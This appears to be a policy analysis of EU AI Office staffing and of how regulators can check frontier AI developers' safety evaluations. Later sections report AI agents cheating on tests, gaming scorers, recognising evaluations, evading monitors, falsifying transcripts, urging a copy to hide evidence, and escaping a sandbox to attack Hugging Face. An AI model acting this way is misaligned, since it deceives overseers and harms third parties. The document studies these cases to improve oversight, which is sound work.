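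The new duties also call for different skills. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the Office some of the powers that national market surveillance authorities use to check products. Those authorities can inspect premises without notice and take products apart to see how they work. An evaluator who can find a dangerous ability in a language model may have no experience with this kind of work.

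In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted 53 additional staff for the Office. They would work on centralised enforcement and on a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Because these posts were meant for new work, filling all of them would still leave the shortage in the supervision of frontier models.

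It is unclear how the 53 relate to the 40 or so contract posts for 2027. The Commission may find some of the 53 by moving officials from other departments, or may place the sandbox staff in a unit that promotes innovation. But if the contract posts are the only staff it adds in response to the Omnibus, the new duties would take up all of them, and A3 would have no more time for Model Reports than it has now.

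### Why specialists are hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, which is less than the UK AI Security Institute offers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, pays research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. The European offices of leading AI companies pay senior technical experts about $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares.

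These figures make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. EU staff pay little tax, so they keep more of their salary than engineers in London or San Francisco do. The company figures also come from websites where employees report their own pay, so they are not fully reliable. The gap is probably still large for the people the Office most needs, because the best engineers earn far more than the average and often receive shares.

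Gardhouse and colleagues give the same EU pay range for lawyers and policy staff as for engineers. AI companies pay lawyers and policy staff in Europe about $199,000 to $290,000, which is less than they pay senior engineers, so the Commission's offer is least competitive for engineers. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from private companies.

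Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most American and British researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI experts have a European nationality, and that many of those who do move to the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although Baneth thinks this is a political wish and not a written rule. A citizenship requirement is defensible for people who may handle companies' model weights, but it rules out many experienced candidates regardless of their skills.

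Eligible candidates for contract posts have to pass an EU selection test, and hiring takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some applicants had taken other jobs while they waited. The delay probably affects the strongest candidates most, since they are the most likely to have other offers.

Contract agents also get short contracts, initially for one year and renewable up to a total of six, although the Digital Omnibus's recital on staffing refers to "permanent personnel". An engineer who leaves a secure job and moves to Brussels has no guarantee of a second year and must leave by the end of the sixth unless another kind of post comes up. This could hurt enforcement. If a provider challenges a fine in court, the case may outlast the contracts of the engineers who ran the tests, and the Commission's lawyers would have to defend the evidence without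 them.

Turnover can help the Office keep up with frontier models, because knowledge of them goes out of date quickly. A newcomer from a laboratory may know a training method that a colleague with five years in Brussels has never used. But the Commission benefits only if it can replace people about as fast as they leave. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside consultant, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by August 2026. Three known departures are too few to establish a trend, but a unit of fewer than 40 people may have only one or two who know a particular hazard well.

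More money for posts would not solve all of this. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain says that resources are "not everything" and calls for competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication. The Commission could shorten its procedures without hiring anyone. Paying engineers more than lawyers of the same grade would be harder, because the pay scales cover all EU institutions.

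### The Commission's view

The Commission describes its capacity more favourably. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Delescluse told an event in London in early 2026 that the unit was already in contact with most providers. He also said it had the means to push companies to use state-of-the-art methods for model evaluation and risk assessment. The Commission can also call on the 60-member scientific panel.

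This responds well to the concern that the unit is a group of generalist officials. It responds less well to the complaint about numbers, because Virkkunen did not say how many models the unit could examine in a year. Cybersecurity expertise also doesn't help much in assessing a provider's tests for biological weapons.

### How many would be enough?

Voss made the best-known demand in December 2024, when he called for A2 and A3 to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025, nearly three times as many as they had in August 2026. He based the figure on the 200 people Virkkunen had promised for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and thought the AI Act deserved the same. He added that the UK already had 150 people working on advanced AI without a law to enforce. These comparisons show how many people governments were willing to assign to similar problems, but Voss did not estimate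 how long the work on each model would take.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. These experts had just spent months deciding what a Model Report should contain, so their estimate of the staff needed to read such reports deserves some weight. It is still an expert guess, because no breakdown of the work has been published.

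Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030, according to Christoph. The recommendation covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so the right comparison is with the staff of A3 and the part of A2 that works on models, not with the Office's total of more than 140. Christoph says Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160.

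Eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter in July 2026 making the same request, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website. The letter uses Pour Demain's number and date, so it is best read as support for that estimate rather than a second calculation.

Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, which they say has 30 employees for a narrower task, mostly the risks of AI agents. They conclude that the Office will struggle to cover the full range of risks. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to the Office, because METR also develops new test methods, which a regulator can use once they are public.

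None of this proves that the Office needs 160 or 200 people, and there is a reasonable case for a small team that chooses its targets. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a small team can get to know each one well. Visible cases can also influence companies that are not under investigation. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year, but by his account platforms that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. Rapid growth also carries a risk. If the Commission has to lower its hiring standards to fill posts, one careless test could ruin a case.

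The Digital Services Act is an imperfect precedent for a small team because its enforcers were more numerous and more experienced. A selective regulator also has to know which companies to investigate, and AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mainly on complaints. It treats those 36 as the whole enforcement staff, which leaves out A2 and the national authorities, but the concern still applies to A3 alone. An employee may complain about a test result that managers have hidden, but not about a weak test that everyone at the company believes is good. Only an outside expert who reads the report is likely to notice that the test is weak. The Office can therefore be selective about which companies it investigates, but it should still read every Model Report.

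Voss was still dissatisfied in autumn 2026. Uuk's newsletter reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He also criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such fast changes, and hiring alone would not fix those.

### A worked example of capacity

A rough calculation shows how far 36 people might go. Every input except the headcount is an assumption chosen for illustration:

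- Each person has 200 working days a year after holidays, illness and training, which gives the unit 7,200 days.
- Reviewing one Model Report takes 100 person-days, for example five people for four weeks.
- Twelve providers each file four new or updated reports a year, which makes 48.

The 48 reports take 4,800 days, or two-thirds of the total. If an investigation occupies eight people for half of their time over a year, it takes 800 days, so the remaining 2,400 would be enough for three. But if the unit spends a quarter of its time on guidelines, meetings, management and briefings for the commissioner, it has only 5,400 days for reports and investigations. The reports would then leave 600 days, which is not enough for one investigation.

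If the number of reports doubles to 96, reading them would take 9,600 days, a third more than the unit has. The staff would have to spend less time on each report or leave some unread. But 48 people could read them all properly, far fewer than the 100 or 160 that critics have asked for.

The Office needs numbers that high only if it also tests many models itself. Suppose that running its own tests on one model takes another 300 person-days:

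| Work in one year | Person-days | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Review 48 reports | 4,800 | 24 |
| Review 96 reports | 9,600 | 48 |
| Review 96 reports and test 24 of the models | 16,800 | 84 |
| Review 96 reports and test all 96 models | 38,400 | 192 |

Much of the disagreement about staffing may be about how often the Office should repeat a provider's tests to check the results. People who trust most reports and want to test only suspicious models can accept a unit not much bigger than today's, while those who think providers' own tests are unreliable will want several times as many staff.

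Totals like these also hide shortages of particular skills. If three of the 36 are biologists, they have 600 days between them. If each report takes ten of those days, they can handle 48 reports but not 96, and security engineers with spare time cannot do the biologists' work. Retesting needs computing power as well as people, and Gardhouse and colleagues found the Office's plans for obtaining it unclear. Without enough computing power, new evaluators could read more reports but could not run many more tests.

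## Checking a developer's safety evaluations

Much of the work of reviewing a Model Report is finding out how the provider ran its tests, because a small change in the set-up can multiply a score. Public documents from 2026, including system cards and reports by outside testers, show what evaluators at the AI Office would have to ask. In a system card, a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

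### Which model did the developer test?

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often starts safety tests before the final version exists. SecureBio, an organisation that tests what models know about biology, had two pre-release checkpoints of one model and ran four sets of questions on the more recent one. If a company keeps training after such a test, the result may understate what the released model can do. The reviewer therefore needs an exact identifier for each tested version and a list of later changes.

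Two products can share the same model weights and still differ in ability. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI (2026) generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could affect the risk. An evaluator would want to check those choices because in hacking, for example, one success among many parallel attempts may be enough.

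Sometimes the released configuration is the wrong one to test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) says it ran its tests for catastrophic risk on Mythos to measure the underlying ability. That is the right choice for checking what the model can do, since safeguards can fail, but checking whether the safeguards work requires testing Fable as customers use it.

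Companies also draw conclusions about one model from tests of another. Anthropic concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, was below its higher risk thresholds partly because more capable models were below them. In biology, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without experts or human participants. But Haiku did better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku struggled to turn those predictions into new designs, so the exception may not matter, but a biologist should look at it before accepting the comparison.

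### Was elicitation strong enough?

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it correctly. SecureBio compared the new checkpoint with two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. On the questions they did answer, the older models scored higher than the checkpoint.

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 30%, but it scored 75% on the questions it answered. The 30% reflects its ability only if it didn't know the answer to any question it refused, and the 75% only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. An evaluator would rather repeat the test on a version that does not refuse. For its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions.

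A model's score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three highest settings. An evaluator who sees scores still rising at the maximum setting in a safety report should suspect that the test has not reached the model's limit.

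Spending is a poor measure of how well a test elicits a model's capabilities. Astra's best run on the Standard harness was also the cheapest, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2%. A provider that reports a large testing budget has not shown that it tested the model well.

### What did the harness contribute?

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize switched from its Standard harness to its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary.

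These two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so they are not quite comparable. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, 36 points higher than with the Standard harness. At "high" effort, which produced the 99.9% score, the gain was 45 points. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

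In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

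OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its products. It had good reason to look for the fault behind a low score on a well-known benchmark, because such a score is embarrassing. But a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge is good news for the company, so its engineers have less reason to ask whether the harness is limiting the model's performance. A reviewer could ask whether the safety team's harness was as good as the one used for the scores in the launch announcement.

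The right harness depends on the claim being tested. A shared, simple harness is best for comparing models, but testers who want to find out what a criminal could do need the strongest harness a criminal could plausibly build or obtain. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Combined performance is the relevant measure in a hacking test, since real attackers also have tools.

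Results from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, a large improvement but smaller than the published comparison suggested.

### How many runs did the testers make?

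A language model can succeed at a task and fail at it an hour later, so testers have to repeat the task. The UK AI Security Institute gave two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts each at a simulated cyberattack. One version succeeded in three attempts and the other in six. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the second version is twice as good.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

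(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 31% to 83% for 6. These intervals overlap widely, but that does not rule out a real difference, so a statistician would also compare the two results directly. Fisher's exact test shows that if the two versions were equally able, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

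The test therefore does not show whether one version is better or the two are equal. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The difference between the versions hardly matters for many safety decisions, because both can finish the exercise. If the true success rate is 30%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. A security specialist has to judge whether a real attacker would get ten attempts or whether the defenders would notice the first.

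Small samples are most misleading when every run fails. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%, and if it fails all 40, the rate could still be as high as about 9%. So even if the invented company Varga had set up its hacking test properly, its 40 failures would not have shown that the model was harmless.

A large number of runs can also give false confidence. Anthropic reports that attackers took control of Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts while it was operating a computer, compared with 5 for Opus 5, and rightly says that this difference could be noise. But the 2,800 attempts were 200 tries at each of 14 test cases, so they give a precise measure of resistance in those cases and much less evidence about resistance in others.

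### What counts as a success?

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the time. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on those 31.

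In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

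METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for learning what work a user could trust the model to do. But it probably understates the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, finding the answer key earns the same score as writing the software. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

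The cheating itself matters to a regulator because exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking. The reviewer needs the transcripts and a description of how the testers looked for cheating, because the results count any cheating they missed as success. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A provider could therefore lower its reported cheating rate by rewriting the instructions, without changing the model.

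METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. That judgement may well be right, but a reviewer should notice that METR made little use of the time horizon and relied mainly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied.

### Did the model recognise the test?

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR this reasoning in raw form. Evaluators can also repeat a task in a more realistic setting and see whether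 the model behaves differently. Neither check is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Evaluation awareness makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 in scenarios designed to tempt it to leave a sandbox, the closed computer environment it was working in. The model tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, none of them serious, and Anthropic attributes the low rate to recent changes in training. But it based some of the scenarios on the kind of environment it uses for training, so the model may have become more careful in general, or it may have learned to recognise situations like these. An evaluator would want results from scenarios that look nothing like the training.

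OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to deceive people or get around restrictions, and telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company able to detect such behavior would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, which could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

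This argument is reasonable, but a regulator that accepts it cannot treat a falling rate of misbehavior as progress until it knows how the company reduced the rate. METR believes that tests before release cannot show this, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden task without a monitor catching it. The monitor almost always caught the model when it could read the model's chain of thought. When it could not, Opus 5.5 completed the task undetected 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic's monitors do read the chain of thought in practice, so the reviewer has to find out how Anthropic knows that this reasoning is honest.

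### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Even a well-run test may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so it adds safeguards, but concludes that the model is below CB-2.

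Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which was below CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. It adds that expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to obtain dangerous help) found no improvement on those weaknesses. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace scarce human experts.

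An evaluator can check the comparison with Mythos 5.1 without knowing much biology. Both models should have had the same tools and number of attempts, and the tests must be hard enough to reveal a difference in ability. If both models score close to the maximum, their similar scores are only weak evidence that they are equally capable.

The evaluator should also trace the comparison back to earlier models, because small gains can add up to cross a threshold unnoticed if the company compares each model only with its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 had itself shown modest gains over Mythos 5 in automated tests. In its June card, Anthropic called the decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

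A biologist has to judge whether the weaknesses would stop a weapons project. New ideas may matter less if a competent change to a known agent would be dangerous enough, and a trained scientist might correct a misread paper in an afternoon. The unnoticed errors are the least convincing part of the evidence because, although they could ruin a beginner's project, a team with its own experts might catch them, and such a team is more likely to attempt a new weapon.

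How much those errors matter also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Errors that an expert team would catch matter less under the old wording than under the new. The June card's contrary finding, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, bears more directly on the old wording. Although a lawyer can spot the change in the text, a regulator needs a biologist to judge which dangerous models might now fall below the threshold.

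Regulators need both an evaluation specialist and a biologist to check trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. An evaluation specialist would point out that groups this small can miss a moderate effect and ask how Anthropic assigned people to them. A biologist would check whether the rubric rewards the steps hardest to carry out in a real laboratory.

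*Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with a model's help. The protocols had an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. An evaluator would notice that Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that chance may explain part of the differences. A biologist would care less about the average than about whether a single critical failure would stop the work, and whether the participants could have repaired it.

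### Reading, rescoring or rerunning

Staff can check a provider's evidence by reading the report, by scoring the provider's recorded runs again, or by running the tests themselves.

| | Read the report | Rescore the runs | Rerun the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Results, settings and reasoning | Complete transcripts and scoring rules | The model, sometimes without its safeguards, and a suitable harness |
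| **Main cost** | Expert time | Expert time and modest computing power | Expert time and often heavy computing power |
| **Errors it can catch** | Weak arguments, small samples, the wrong model version | Cheating, leaked answers, faulty grading | Weak elicitation, harness effects, lucky or unlucky runs |
| **Errors it can miss** | Anything the provider left out | Abilities that the provider's set-up never brought out | A badly chosen threshold or a test unrelated to the real danger |

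METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows why reading a developer's evidence and testing its model complement each other. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

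The review found weaknesses that more test runs would not have revealed. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from surveys of its staff, and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

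The Opus 5.5 system card reports that the model scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, well below the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its researchers. A regulator could confirm the 55.8% by rerunning the test, but the 85% is a judgement, and the conclusion that the model can't replace those researchers depends equally on both figures.

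Rescoring existing results often gives the most information for the effort. METR got its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data by treating the cheating differently. Sometimes rescoring leads to a small rerun. In a correction to its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic identified 11 questions in a web-search test that the model had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked answers and ran those questions again, and the model got 5 of the 11 right. The overall score fell only from 82.62% to 82.07%, but the same kind of leak could affect the score far more in a safety test with 20 questions.

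Repeating all of a developer's evaluations is expensive. ARC Prize's tests of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses cost about $359,000. That would cover a year's base pay for three to seven senior technical staff at the AI Office, at the rates Gardhouse and colleagues report. The two runs at maximum effort, one on each harness, cost about $43,000 and would have revealed most of the difference between the harnesses. An experienced evaluator who knows which runs to choose can save a regulator a lot of money.

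The AI Office can also use outside tests, but its staff have to know the terms on which the testers worked. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

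## Security expertise and the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, as good elicitation requires, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face's live systems. A regulator reviewing a test like this needs evaluators to judge the score and security specialists to judge whether the test was safe to run.

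### How the intrusion came to light

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

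Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A security specialist at a regulator would probably start with the decision of 27 June. The monitoring tool had worked and the responders had found the right evaluation, but they lacked either the authority to stop it or an understanding of what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of those messages at the time.

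The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents acting against its own infrastructure, but did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI began containment that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

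Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A duty to report serious incidents cannot help a regulator during such a gap, because the provider does not yet know it has anything to report. Staff who follow security news and talk to victims may hear of an incident sooner than those who wait for the provider's report.

### What each investigation could see

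OpenAI investigated with the help of the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents METR and Redwood's joint findings. OpenAI's 37-page report and the 91-page joint report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026).

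| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigators** | Teams from across the company, CrowdStrike, outside lawyers | Three researchers |
| **Time** | About five weeks from 20 July to publication | Six days at OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| **Main records** | Its own systems and alerts, preserved files, information from Hugging Face | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
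| **Period covered** | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| **Skills most needed** | Digital forensics, cloud security, incident response | Model evaluation, statistics, interpretation of chains of thought |

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the attack was a by-product of the models trying to solve the evaluation. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board joined the attack.

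The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by keeping answer keys off the internet. That would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer, so the company would have to remove the impossible tasks and change the training that makes its models so persistent. A regulator with only the company's account could not have checked which explanation was right, because the evidence is in the agents' reasoning.

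The joint investigation also shows that the evidence investigators see depends on who selects the records. OpenAI first gave the three researchers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the second added roughly 1,000 transcripts, and the first had contained only about a fifth of the final total. Even a company acting in good faith could answer a regulator's request for "the relevant transcripts" with a similarly incomplete set. The engineers drafting the request should ask for the search terms as well as the results.

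To check the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any statistician could design this check, which requires only that the regulator hold two separate records of the same events.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In more than 7% of them, an agent had at some point made it look as if it had run a different command. The researchers found only small experiments of this kind, but many agents also aimed to edit their transcripts afterwards, and the researchers could not rule out that some had succeeded. Investigators normally trust a log unless a human intruder could have changed it. Here the agents under investigation had been trying to falsify the record, so investigators need copies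 stored out of the agents' reach. Hugging Face's own logs are valuable for the same reason.

Nobody could have read all of this material. At 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, or about 40 working years. Many of the transcripts were several times that long. The researchers had to use AI agents for most of the reading, and the agents made mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

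The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if its own confidentiality rules allowed that. It would also need a budget for model use, since the three researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

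### What still rests on OpenAI's word

Outsiders have verified only part of what happened, even after the joint report. The researchers did not examine the incidents during training in May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They read almost no transcripts from before 7 July. OpenAI claims the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one of those safeguards, the filters for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

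These gaps matter a great deal to a regulator that wants to prove negligence. The best evidence would show what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and 5 July, and why they let the evaluations continue. Investigators need the internal messages and interviews with the people who were on call, because the agents' transcripts would not settle those questions.

The terms of access also limited the joint investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the researchers say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They say they also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, they say, but they stand by their conclusions. A regulator that can compel a company to hand over evidence has less reason to worry about this, because it doesn't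 need to be invited.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It would also require people who understand reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), which few forensic investigators do.

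### Four kinds of security work

The intrusion raised four security problems that call for different specialists. The sub-profiles matched to them below are again inferred from the skills in the Commission's July call.

| Work | Question for a reviewer | Closest sub-profile |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Could a thief, an employee or an AI agent copy them? | AI security, with AI infrastructure for the data centres |
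| Containing models under test | If one barrier fails, what stops the model, and who notices? | AI security, with AI software engineering and the loss-of-control experts in "risk areas" |
| Assessing offensive capability | What could the model do to a real, defended network? | The hacking experts in "risk areas", with AI safety for the design of tests |
| Investigating incidents | What happened, in what order, and can the records prove it? | None by name; AI security comes closest, with AI audit and compliance for the records |

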